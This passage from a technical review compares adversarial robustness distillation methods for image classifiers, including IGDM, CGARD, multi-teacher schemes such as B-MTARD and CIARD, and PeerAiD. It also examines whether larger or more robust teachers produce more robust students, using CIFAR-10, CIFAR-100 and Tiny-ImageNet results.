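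D can be the KL divergence or a simpler distance, with nearly identical results. Suppose the teacher's scores for cat at the two images are 2.6 and 3.4, while the student's are 2.0 and 4.0. The teacher's score changes by 0.8 and the student's by 2.0, and the loss penalises the difference between these changes. It can penalise such a difference even when the networks agree exactly on the clean image.

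One such comparison matches the gradients only along δ. Lee and colleagues take δ from the attack that the main method already uses. It points in a direction where the output changes a lot, and this direction changes during training, so the comparisons gradually cover many directions.

The table shows the AutoAttack accuracy of students trained first without IGDM and then with it. The students are ResNet-18 models, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where they are a close variant. The teachers' AutoAttack accuracy is 56.94% on CIFAR-10, 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 21.78% on Tiny-ImageNet.

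| Main method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.49% → 50.20% | 24.77% → 28.79% | 19.48% → 20.57% |
| IAD | 50.09% → 51.09% | 25.15% → 27.76% | 19.10% → 20.69% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% → 53.10% | 26.76% → 29.78% | 17.65% → 18.35% |
| AdaAD | 52.79% → 54.02% | 28.06% → 30.32% | 20.60% → 21.17% |

IGDM helps in all twelve cases, by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and about 3 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stays about the same or rises. The CIFAR-100 gain depends on the teacher. With a weaker teacher that scores 30.57% under AutoAttack, IGDM adds 1.1 to 2.1 points to the same four methods. Lee and colleagues chose IGDM's weight separately for each experiment by grid search, while the main methods kept their published settings, which gives IGDM a small advantage.

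IGDM also offers a faster alternative to AdaAD's attack. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD reached 28.06% and took 10.62 minutes per epoch. When Lee and colleagues added IGDM and removed the teacher from the attack, the student reached 29.34% and each epoch took 3.36 minutes. With IGDM and the teacher in the attack, it reached 30.32%, but each epoch took 11.21 minutes.

The best evidence that too much smoothness is harmful comes from another of their experiments, which replaced the teacher's difference in the IGDM loss with zero. This trains the student to give the same output at x + δ and x − δ. Adding this version to ARD lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 57.73% at the smallest weight and to 47.61% at the largest, and AutoAttack accuracy never exceeded 26%. Using the teacher's actual difference gave 61.62% clean accuracy and 28.79% AutoAttack accuracy. The student benefits from learning how much the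 teacher's output varies, as Huang and colleagues had argued.

### CGARD: separate images for student and teacher

AdaAD runs both networks on the same altered image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed using two, in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. Their method, CGARD, looks for one image that is hard for the student, x_S, and another that is easy for the teacher, x_T, both within 8/255 of the clean image x:

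maximise over x_S and x_T: the symmetric KL divergence between S(x_S) and T(x_T)

subject to: CE(y, T(x_T)) ≤ CE(y, T(x))

The symmetric divergence is the average of the KL divergences in the two orders. The condition means that the teacher must give the true class at least as much probability on x_T as on the clean image. In the running example, the teacher could give cat a probability of 0.80 on x_T, but not 0.70. Both images start very close to x and move for ten steps of 2/255. If a step breaks the condition, the algorithm moves x_T back to the clean image before the next step.

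The student's output on x_S then has two targets:

(1 − α) · KL( T(x_T) ‖ S(x_S) ) + α · KL( T(x_S) ‖ S(x_S) )

The first term uses the teacher's label for an image on which the teacher does well. The second term, which has a weight of 0.7, uses the teacher's label for the image that attacks the student, as in AdaAD.

Li and colleagues justify the easier image with a bound. A lower cross-entropy guarantees a larger gap between the teacher's score for the true class and its highest score for any wrong class, so changing the teacher's answer takes a larger perturbation. The bound shows that the teacher's answer is stable at x_T, but not that its probabilities there make a better label. A lower loss also brings the label closer to a hard label, and Lee and Chung later found that AdaAD and IGDM both fail with some confident teachers.

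Li and colleagues tested CGARD's parts on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that scores 54.33% under AutoAttack:

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential search: x_T first, then x_S | 84.25% | 51.01% |
| Joint search, label from x_T only | 82.64% | 51.84% |
| Joint search, label from x_S only | 83.13% | 51.83% |
| Joint search, both labels (CGARD) | 82.96% | 52.46% |

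The sequential search fixes x_T before searching for x_S, so x_T can't respond to changes in the student's output. Compared with sequential search, joint search raises robustness by 1.45 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.29 points, so much of its benefit may be the usual tradeoff between the two. The sequential version also builds x_T by a different procedure and uses a one-way KL divergence, so the order of the searches is not the only difference.

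Using both labels adds about 0.6 points over using either alone. The two single-label versions are equally robust, which suggests that neither the attacked image nor the easier one is clearly better for querying the teacher. In Li and colleagues' reproduction of AdaAD with the same teacher, the student scored 84.28% on clean images and 52.02% under AutoAttack. CGARD's robust accuracy is 0.44 points higher than that, and its clean accuracy is 1.32 points lower.

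### Averaged labels, triangles and intermediate steps

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the teacher's outputs on the clean and attacked images as the label. In this section's first example, that label would be about 0.64 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.01 for truck. With a ResNet-18 student, DARD scored 47.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 45.78% for ARD, and 23.44% against 21.54% on CIFAR-100. The gain may not come from the averaged label alone, because DARD also uses a new attack that shifts its weight from correctly classified to misclassified images as the steps proceed. ARD was also a weak baseline, scoring below plain PGD-AT (46.63%) in the same CIFAR-10 experiment. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its usual CIFAR form has under a million weights, fewer than a tenth as many as the student.

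Wang and colleagues' MMARD adds a term to AdaAD's loss. The probabilities in the clean output, the attacked output and the hard label form the corners of a triangle, and the term trains the student to match the teacher's angle at the hard-label corner. This angle reflects how the output moves under attack relative to the correct answer. Adding the term raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.05% to 52.50% at the best weight, but lowered it to 51.86% at twice that weight. Wang and colleagues did not include AdaAD among their baselines, so their reported 1-point lead over RSLAD reflects AdaAD's attack and label as well as the new term.

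The attack also produces several intermediate images before the final one, and most methods discard them. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues use them in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*. Their method, DARWIN, trains the student to match the teacher's output on each intermediate image. It gives more weight to images from later steps, and to images on which the student's probability for the true class is far from the teacher's probability for that class on the clean image. The attack uses only the student, so the method needs extra forward passes through the teacher but no teacher gradients.

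On their own, the intermediate images raised a ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 51.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.32% to 26.95% on CIFAR-100, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 and 0.7 points. The full method also attacks images towards chosen wrong classes and pushes apart the student's outputs for the two kinds of attack. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.24% and 27.26% and more than recovered the lost clean accuracy.

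## Two teachers, or a teacher trained with the student

A student that copies a single robust teacher also copies its mistakes on clean images, and robust teachers make many. The TRADES WideResNet-34-10 misclassifies 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images, while a much smaller ResNet-56 trained without attacks misclassifies 7%. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the robust WideResNet-70-16 that Zi and colleagues used misclassifies 39%, compared with 23% for a WideResNet-22-6 trained without attacks.

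One remedy is to add a second teacher, trained in the ordinary way, to label the clean images. Another is to replace the fixed teacher with a network that trains alongside the student. SAAD-C, a later method from Lee and Chung, tries to raise clean accuracy with only one teacher. Below, R is the robust teacher and N is the ordinary one.

### AKD2

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used both kinds of teacher in AKD2, the method against robust overfitting that IAD-II extends. Its loss is

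λ₁ · CE(y, S(x′)) + λ₂ · KL( R(x′) ‖ S(x′) ) + λ₃ · KL( N(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

AKD2 combines this with averaging the student's weights over the later part of training. All three targets apply to the attacked image, so AKD2 never uses the ordinary teacher's labels for clean images, where they are most reliable.

Jung and colleagues later measured the overfitting on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Between the best and last checkpoints, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 3.2 points for PGD-AT and by 0.4 for AKD2. It hardly changed for RSLAD, which has no ordinary teacher, so a second teacher isn't necessary to prevent overfitting.

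Adding a second, ordinary teacher may improve clean accuracy more than robustness. With WideResNet-34-10 students on CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues measured 87.83% clean and 54.25% AutoAttack accuracy for AKD2, against 83.80% and 52.37% for RSLAD. But AKD2 also used hard labels and weight averaging, which RSLAD did not, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second teacher.

### MTARD and B-MTARD

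Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, gave each teacher its own images. The attack is the same as ARD's, and the outer loss has no hard label:

w_N · KL( N(x) ‖ S(x) ) + w_R · KL( R(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

The two terms can pull the student toward different outputs for the same image. For a photograph of a cat, the ordinary teacher might give "cat" a probability of 0.998, while the robust teacher gives the same class 0.55 on the attacked version. Matching both teaches the student to change its output when the image is attacked, and the second term of TRADES penalises that change.

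The first version of the method, MTARD, balances how fast the student learns from the two teachers. It divides each term's current loss by its loss at the start of training to get the fraction still to be learned, then gradually shifts weight towards the term with the larger fraction. If this fraction is 0.2 for the clean term and 0.6 for the attacked term, the target weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. At each training step, the actual weights move 2.5% of the way towards these targets.

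B-MTARD also balances how sharp the teachers' outputs are, measured by entropy, −Σ p_i · log p_i, which is 0 for a hard label and 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. Without balancing, the ordinary ResNet-56 had an average entropy of about 0.05 on clean images, and the robust WideResNet had 0.96 on attacked ones. After every training step, B-MTARD raises the temperature of the teacher with the lower entropy by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. The student's temperature stays at 1. By the end of training, the teachers' entropies were 1.05 and 0.98.

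Zhao and colleagues justify balancing the teachers' entropies by treating lower entropy as a sign of greater knowledge, so that teachers with equal entropy have equal knowledge. By that measure, a hard label contains the most knowledge, which seems to conflict with the usual reason for distillation. A simpler explanation is that balancing makes the labels more compatible, because the student no longer has to make a nearly certain prediction on one image and an uncertain one on a slightly altered copy.

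Whatever the reason, balancing helped. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD was 0.8 points more accurate than MTARD on clean images and 1.3 points more robust under AutoAttack.

### CIARD

*CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) kept the two teachers and added two components. The first addresses a problem that Zhu and colleagues had observed, which is that a fixed teacher gets worse on the student's attacks as training continues. After 50 of the 300 epochs, CIARD starts training the robust teacher too, with the loss CE(y, R(x′)), where x′ is an image that attacks the student.

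The second component is a "push" term. It selects the attacked images that the ordinary teacher misclassifies and rewards the student for disagreeing with that teacher on them:

w_N · KL( N(x) ‖ S(x) ) + w_R · KL( R(x′) ‖ S(x′) ) − λ · D( N(x′), S(x′) )

D is a KL divergence at temperature 4.

Retraining the robust teacher was meant to preserve its robustness. In an ablation with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 0.87 points but PGD accuracy by only 0.19, and it lengthened each epoch from 111 to 141 seconds. Adding the push term then raised clean accuracy by another 0.23 points and PGD accuracy by another 0.51.

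### What the clean accuracy costs

In the opening table of *CIARD*, which compares MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10, MTARD and CIARD have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than ARD. Clean accuracy is 83.43% for ARD, 89.26% for MTARD and 89.51% for CIARD, and robust accuracy is 57.03%, 57.84% and 59.10%, respectively. However, the table measures robustness against FGSM, a weak attack, and omits RSLAD, which scores 59.47% on the same test, higher than all three.

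The results differ under AutoAttack. The figures below come from Zhao and colleagues, except for the CIARD row, which comes from the supplement to *CIARD*. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.11 / 48.20 | 83.43 / 46.60 | 60.11 / 25.71 | 60.45 / 24.86 |
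| RSLAD | 83.99 / 50.98 | 83.20 / 50.23 | 58.25 / 26.50 | 59.01 / 26.33 |
| MTARD | 87.36 / 46.18 | 89.26 / 41.02 | 64.30 / 21.31 | 67.01 / 21.61 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20 / 47.44 | 89.09 / 44.58 | 65.08 / 23.98 | 66.13 / 24.01 |
| CIARD | 88.87 / 48.88 | 88.90 / 46.31 | – | – |

Compared with RSLAD, every two-teacher student gains clean accuracy but loses robustness. MTARD's MobileNetV2 gains 6 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and loses 9 under AutoAttack. CIARD loses the least robustness for each point of clean accuracy it gains, with gains of 5 to 6 points and losses of 2 to 4.

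The comparison with ARD may understate how much robustness CIARD loses in exchange for its gain in clean accuracy. CIARD's AutoAttack accuracy is 0.7 points higher than ARD's on ResNet-18 and 0.3 points lower on MobileNetV2, but ARD does poorly in this comparison. In Zi and colleagues' experiments with the same kind of teacher, ARD reached 49.19% on ResNet-18 and 48.34% on MobileNetV2, which would put CIARD behind on both networks.

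The ordinary teacher may cause only part of the loss of robustness. All three methods use the robust teacher's output on the attacked image as a label, but MTARD and B-MTARD generate the attack without using the teacher. In Zi and colleagues' tests, combining this kind of label with this kind of attack slightly lowered robustness even with one teacher.

B-MTARD compares better with other methods on Tiny-ImageNet. With a variant of ResNet-18, it scored 56.81% on clean images and 17.71% under AutoAttack, beating RSLAD on both (48.78% and 17.11%). ARD was more robust than B-MTARD, at 19.91% under AutoAttack, but had lower clean accuracy, at 53.22%.

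Zhao and colleagues use the unweighted average of clean and robust accuracy to rank the methods and to choose each method's best checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, B-MTARD narrowly beats RSLAD by this measure (67.82% to 67.49%). But high clean accuracy alone can raise the average substantially, so an ordinary ResNet-18 with no robustness still scores 47.29%.

### Matching the features of both teachers

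*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary teacher to an earlier method, Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD). The information bottleneck is the principle that a network's internal features should keep what helps predict the label and discard the rest of the image. Because this is hard to compute directly, IBD trains the student's features to match those of a robust teacher. Learned weights determine which teacher layer is compared with which student layer.

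In the first of their two methods, Double Distillation, the loss is

0.1 · CE( N(x), S(x) ) + 0.9 · CE( R(x′), S(x′) ) + 0.8 · (difference between the features of R and S on x′)

Joint Distillation also matches the ordinary teacher's features on clean images. With a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.62% | 51.78% |
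| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| Double Distillation with B-MTARD's balancing | 85.12% | 50.37% |
| Joint Distillation with B-MTARD's balancing | 86.77% | 47.14% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% |

With only a tenth of the label weight on clean images, the ordinary teacher adds less than half a point of clean accuracy and leaves robustness unchanged. When Takahashi and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with B-MTARD's balancing, Joint Distillation gained 2.75 points on clean images and lost 4.75 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Joint Distillation scored 59.45% on clean images and 28.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.28% and 29.04% for IBD and 65.25% and 23.06% for B-MTARD. So far, a second teacher has mostly moved students along the usual tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness.

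Takahashi and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which penalises a large gap between the two. By this measure, B-MTARD scores 60.00% on CIFAR-10, below even PGD-AT at 60.74%. Which method has the "better tradeoff" can thus depend on the choice of average.

The second teacher also helps small students least. For a student with 21 million weights, Joint Distillation raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points over IBD and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 points. For a student with 1 million weights, it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by the same amount. Training with either new method takes about 1.5 times as long as training with IBD.

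### PeerAiD: a teacher trained on the student's attacks

PeerAiD has no pretrained teacher. Two networks start from random weights, the student S and a peer P, and train together on images that attack the student. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD searches for the permitted image x′ that maximises KL( P(x) ‖ S(x′) ). This is RSLAD's attack with the peer as the teacher.
2. The peer trains on x′ with the loss γ₁ · CE(y, P(x′)) + γ₂ · KL( S(x′) ‖ P(x′) ).
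3. The student trains with the loss λ₁ · CE(y, S(x′)) + λ₂ · KL( P(x′) ‖ S(x′) ) + λ₃ · KL( S(x) ‖ S(x′) ).

This procedure never attacks the peer, so the peer specializes in resisting attacks on the student. Jung and colleagues compared PeerAiD with earlier methods, using ResNet-18 as both student and teacher. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
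|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.21 / 46.79 | 57.30 / 21.84 | 46.25 / 17.80 |
| RSLAD | 81.00 / 51.03 | 55.45 / 25.96 | 43.19 / 17.17 |
| AKD2 | 83.99 / 50.12 | 58.84 / 25.83 | 50.47 / 20.01 |
| PeerAiD | 85.01 / 52.57 | 59.35 / 27.33 | 55.19 / 21.67 |

PeerAiD has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The largest gains are on Tiny-ImageNet, where it beats AKD2, the best earlier method, by 4.72 points on clean images and 1.66 under AutoAttack. The robustness gain depends heavily on weight averaging, which both methods use. Without it, PeerAiD scored 54.01% on clean images and 20.00% under AutoAttack, which made it no more robust than AKD2 with averaging, though its clean accuracy was still 3.5 points higher. The lead on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because Li and colleagues reran PeerAiD and RSLAD for *CARD* and found PeerAiD less robust.

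Training a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 took 30.5 hours with PeerAiD and 37.9 hours with RSLAD, including 11.6 hours to train the RSLAD teacher. However, a fixed teacher can be reused for many students, while each PeerAiD student needs its own peer.

CARD adapts the teacher after the student has finished training. It freezes the student, trains the robust teacher for 20 epochs to match the student's outputs, and then trains the student for another 30 epochs with the updated teacher. Some of the outputs the teacher matches come from images altered to make the student more accurate, so that the teacher picks up fewer of the student's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, CARD raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with AdaAD from 58.91% to 59.66% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 27.80% to 28.19%. The extra epochs may account for part of these small gains.

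### Whether a teacher needs general robustness

Jung and colleagues tested three ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-100, using attacks crafted against each teacher and attacks crafted against its student. The robust teacher was trained with PGD-AT. The last column shows the student's own accuracy under PGD-20.

| Teacher | Clean | Attacks on the teacher | Attacks on the student | Student's robust accuracy |
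|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| Robust | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
| Ordinary | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer has no robustness of its own and is as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network, yet its student is the most robust of the three. A teacher therefore does not need general robustness. A teacher's accuracy on its student's attacked images does not determine the student's robustness either. The ordinary teacher classifies more of these images correctly than the robust teacher does, but the ordinary teacher's student is 10 points less robust. This comparison is imperfect because each teacher faced attacks on a different student.

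It is also unclear how much the student learns from the peer's labels. According to the supplement by Jung and colleagues, λ₂, the weight on the peer's soft label, is 0 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.035 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the hard label has a weight of 35. If so, the peer influences the student almost entirely through the attack, and its 69% accuracy on attacked images hardly matters. The commands on PeerAiD's code page list the first two weights in the opposite order, which would make the peer's label the main target and almost remove the hard label, though the code may number the terms differently. PeerAiD would be good evidence that specialised labels are better than generally robust ones only if the peer's label is the main target.

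The robust teacher in this test was also weak. The student trained using RSLAD with a TRADES teacher reached 30.78% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the student taught by the peer, but it was less robust under AutoAttack.

In all these experiments, the student trains on attacked images. The teacher's robustness matters far more when the student trains only on clean images, because the teacher is then its only source of robustness.

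## Does a larger or more robust teacher help?

On CIFAR-10, a large, robust teacher is not reliably better than a small or weak one, though most work on adversarial distillation assumes it is. One teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy produces a student less robust than a network trained by TRADES without a teacher, while another with 56.94% produces one of the best students. The teacher's confidence seems to matter more than its robustness.

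### The case for large teachers

Large networks benefit more from adversarial training than small ones. Mądry and colleagues found that training a very small network against PGD can stop it from learning anything useful, because it has to give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied adversarially trained networks from half to twice the normal size, and robustness to single-step attacks rose consistently with size. The trend was similar for multi-step attacks, with some exceptions. A small network that can't become very robust by itself might be able to copy a large, robust one.

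Distillation could also spread the computation needed for robustness over many students. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. However, robustness doesn't depend only on size. A network a third the size of the previous record holder scored 1 point higher under AutoAttack with the same amount of computation.

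The other argument is that a better teacher should give more accurate soft labels. A soft label shows, for example, that a particular cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Soft labels are also easier for a small network to fit under attack, because it may be able to reach a target of 0.72 for the true class but not a target of 1. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* found that robust networks tend to give smoother outputs, with probabilities that better match how often the networks are right.

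This argument works only if the teacher's labels are soft, but a large network can assign almost all the probability to one class on its training images, even after adversarial training.

### Six teachers of increasing size

Zi and colleagues tested the effect of teacher size by using RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with each of six teachers. The figures below are for each student's best checkpoint, and PGD uses the TRADES settings.

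| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, PGD | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 81.14% | 55.31% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 81.96% | 55.19% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 82.19% | 55.55% | 50.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 83.36% | 55.85% | 50.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 82.96% | 55.17% | 50.27% |

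Zi and colleagues call the rise and fall in the last column "robust saturation". They think a student's robustness drops when the teacher becomes too complex for it to learn from, and they recommend a moderately large teacher.

The evidence for a capacity limit is weak. The students' AutoAttack scores differ by only 1.2 points, and the five students not taught by the WideResNet-34-10 lie within 0.5 points of each other. When Lee and Chung trained RSLAD students three times each, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 0.4 points, so a single run per teacher can't establish the shape of the curve. The decline also depends on the attack, since under PGD the student of the WideResNet-34-20 is within 0.1 points of the best. However, the student of Zi and colleagues' PGD-AT WideResNet scored 51.62%, so the peak may not be pure chance.

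The comparison also mixes size with training method, which changes at the same point as the drop. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but took the two largest from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which used a different method.

A safer reading is that students gained almost nothing from their teachers' extra robustness. From the smallest teacher to the largest, the teachers' robustness rose by 8 points, while their students' fell by half a point. None of the teachers did harm, though, since even the WideResNet-70-16's student was 1 point more robust than a ResNet-18 trained by TRADES (49.23%).

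### Fifteen teachers from RobustBench

Lee and Chung ran a much broader test. They distilled each of 15 RobustBench teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD, IGDM and AKD, Maroto and colleagues' mix of hard labels and teacher outputs. The table shows the RSLAD results for nine of the teachers. RobustBench names each model after the first author and year of its paper.

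| Teacher | Architecture | Weights (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| Bartoldson2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 71.59% | 47.59% |
| Cui2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| Rebuffi2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Gowal2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
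| Gowal2021 | ResNet-18 variant | 13 | 58.50% | 46.61% |
| Chen2021LTD | WideResNet-34-20 | 185 | 57.71% | 50.58% |
| Chen2021LTD | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Sehwag2021 | ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% |

The choice of teacher changes the student's robustness by up to 11 points, far more than in Zi and colleagues' experiment. Neither a teacher's robustness nor its size predicts how robust the student will be. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the student's robust accuracy and the teacher's is about −0.2, and the correlation with the teacher's number of weights is about 0.1.

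Lee and Chung conclude that the gap in capacity between teacher and student can't fully explain the failures. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers are all the same size, yet their students range from 41.08% to 49.56%. The Sehwag2021 teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, but the student still falls short of the 46.46% that TRADES reaches without a teacher.

Size may still matter when the training method stays the same. Three of the sources supplied two teachers each, and in each pair the larger, more robust teacher produced the less robust student. The difference was 1.6 points for Chen2021LTD, 3.5 for Bartoldson2024 and 5.5 for Gowal2021. However, three pairs are not many. A larger network can fit its training images more closely, so these results could also reflect the teacher's confidence instead of a limit on what the student can copy.

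Lee and Chung classified the teachers by their students' average performance over the six methods. They called a robust teacher effective if its students beat TRADES by more than 3 points and ineffective if its students fell more than 3 points short. Only three teachers were effective (Rebuffi2021 and both versions of Chen2021LTD), three were ineffective, and the other nine were in between.

### Confident teachers and adversarial variance

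Lee and Chung examined two teachers from each group in detail. The variance and the transferable share in this table are explained below.

| Teacher | Group | Student, AutoAttack | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021LTD, WideResNet-34-10 | Effective | 52.21% | 0.006 | 98% |
| Rebuffi2021 | Effective | 50.94% | 0.027 | 68% |
| Bartoldson2024, WideResNet-94-16 | Ineffective | 44.07% | 0.083 | 20% |
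| Gowal2021, WideResNet-28-10 | Ineffective | 41.08% | 0.306 | 15% |

The ineffective teachers give low-entropy (nearly certain) outputs on training images perturbed to attack the student. The Bartoldson2024 teacher classifies 98.7% of these images correctly, and the Gowal2021 teacher 99.4%. IAD addresses the opposite problem, in which attacks on the student also fool the teacher. It relies almost completely on a teacher that is confident and correct, and with both of these teachers its students score within 0.2 points of ARD's.

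To explain why confidence does harm, Lee and Chung split the student's expected error under attack into three parts. Let ŷ be the output of one student on an image that attacks it. Students trained on different samples of the data would give different outputs, and ȳ is their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then

average of CE(y, ŷ) = noise + KL( y ‖ ȳ ) + average of KL( ȳ ‖ ŷ )

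The noise term is the uncertainty in the true label, which is zero for a hard label. The adversarial bias is how far the typical student is from the truth. The adversarial variance is how much a student's output depends on the particular images it trained on. High variance is a sign that students have learned quirks of their own training images.

Suppose two students classify an attacked picture of a cat. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, and the other reverses these probabilities. The normalized geometric mean of their predictions is 0.5 for each class, so the bias is 0.69 and the variance is 0.51. These add up to 1.20, the students' average cross-entropy.

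Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting CIFAR-10's training set into two random halves, distilling one student on each, and comparing their outputs on attacked test images. They repeated this with another random split. Dividing the training set into more, smaller parts raised the variance estimates but left the four teachers in the same order. Variance was higher for teachers with lower entropy, and higher variance was associated with greater robust overfitting.

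Part of the link between confidence and variance comes from how variance is calculated. If the two students above had given cat 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, they would still disagree about the animal, but the variance would be only 0.02. A confident teacher trains confident students, and confident students have higher variance whenever they disagree. Higher variance therefore doesn't by itself show that a teacher makes students disagree more often.

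A further experiment isolates the effect of confidence better. Lee and Chung took the Rebuffi2021 teacher, which is effective, and mixed the true label into its outputs:

label = (1 − m) · T(x) + m · (hard label)

With m = 0.5, a soft label of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 for a picture of a cat becomes 0.86, 0.135 and 0.005. This makes the label more accurate, but as m increased, the variance rose steadily and robust overfitting got worse. The teacher was the same throughout, so its architecture, size and robustness can't explain the change. This is the best evidence in the paper that confident labels do harm even when the confidence is justified, but it doesn't show that confidence explains the whole difference between effective and ineffective teachers.

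Most of the harm happens late in training. With the Bartoldson2024 teacher, the RSLAD student's accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 5.44 points from its best epoch to its last. Lee and Chung's main results seem to come from the last epoch, since their PGD-AT ResNet-18 scores 40.85% under AutoAttack, close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues report for theirs at the last of 300 epochs. If so, early stopping would raise the RSLAD student from 47.2% to about 52.6% under PGD-20. Choosing an earlier checkpoint might remove much of the harm from a confident teacher, which may partly explain why Zi and colleagues, who compared best checkpoints, saw so little harm.

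### A teacher trained on soft labels

The best teacher of the 15, Chen2021LTD, learned from soft labels itself. *LTD*, short for low-temperature distillation, starts by training an ordinary network N with hard labels. It then trains the robust network f with the TRADES loss, but replaces the hard label in the clean-image term with N's output at a temperature of about 5:

CE( N₅(x), f(x) ) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

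Suppose N's raw score for cat is 10 points higher than its score for each of the other nine classes. At temperature 1, N gives cat a probability of 0.9996. At temperature 5, it gives cat 0.45 and each of the others 0.06. Fitting hard labels pushes a network's probability for the correct class toward 1 on its training images, but fitting labels like these does not. The second term then trains the network to give equally soft probabilities on attacked images. Such a network can classify every training image correctly and still give its student soft labels.

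The softening also made the teacher more robust. Replacing the hard labels raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 53.08% to 55.09%. The version Lee and Chung used also trains with small adversarial changes to the weights.

LTD softens only the labels and keeps the student f at temperature 1, which avoids the inflated scores that made defensive distillation look robust. But AutoAttack accuracy still fell to 43.85% when the label temperature was 12 and to zero when it was 15, although the network looked almost perfectly robust to the attack used in training.

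### Transferable adversarial samples

Lee and Chung trace the low entropy to a lack of transferable adversarial samples, which are training images for which an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let x′ be the version of image x that attacks the student, and x″ the version that attacks the teacher. The image is transferable if

KL( T(x′) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x′) ‖ T(x″) )

This means that the teacher's output on the student's attacked image is closer to its output under its own attack than to its output on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives a cat a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.40 under its own attack, with the rest going to dog. If it gives cat 0.60 on the student's attacked image, the divergence is 0.56 from the clean output and 0.08 from the output under its own attack, so the image is transferable even though the teacher still classifies it correctly. If it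 gives cat 0.90, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.55, and the image is not transferable.

The share of training examples that are transferable predicts the student's robustness far better than the teacher's size or robustness does. Across the 15 teachers, that share's correlation with the RSLAD student's AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.9.

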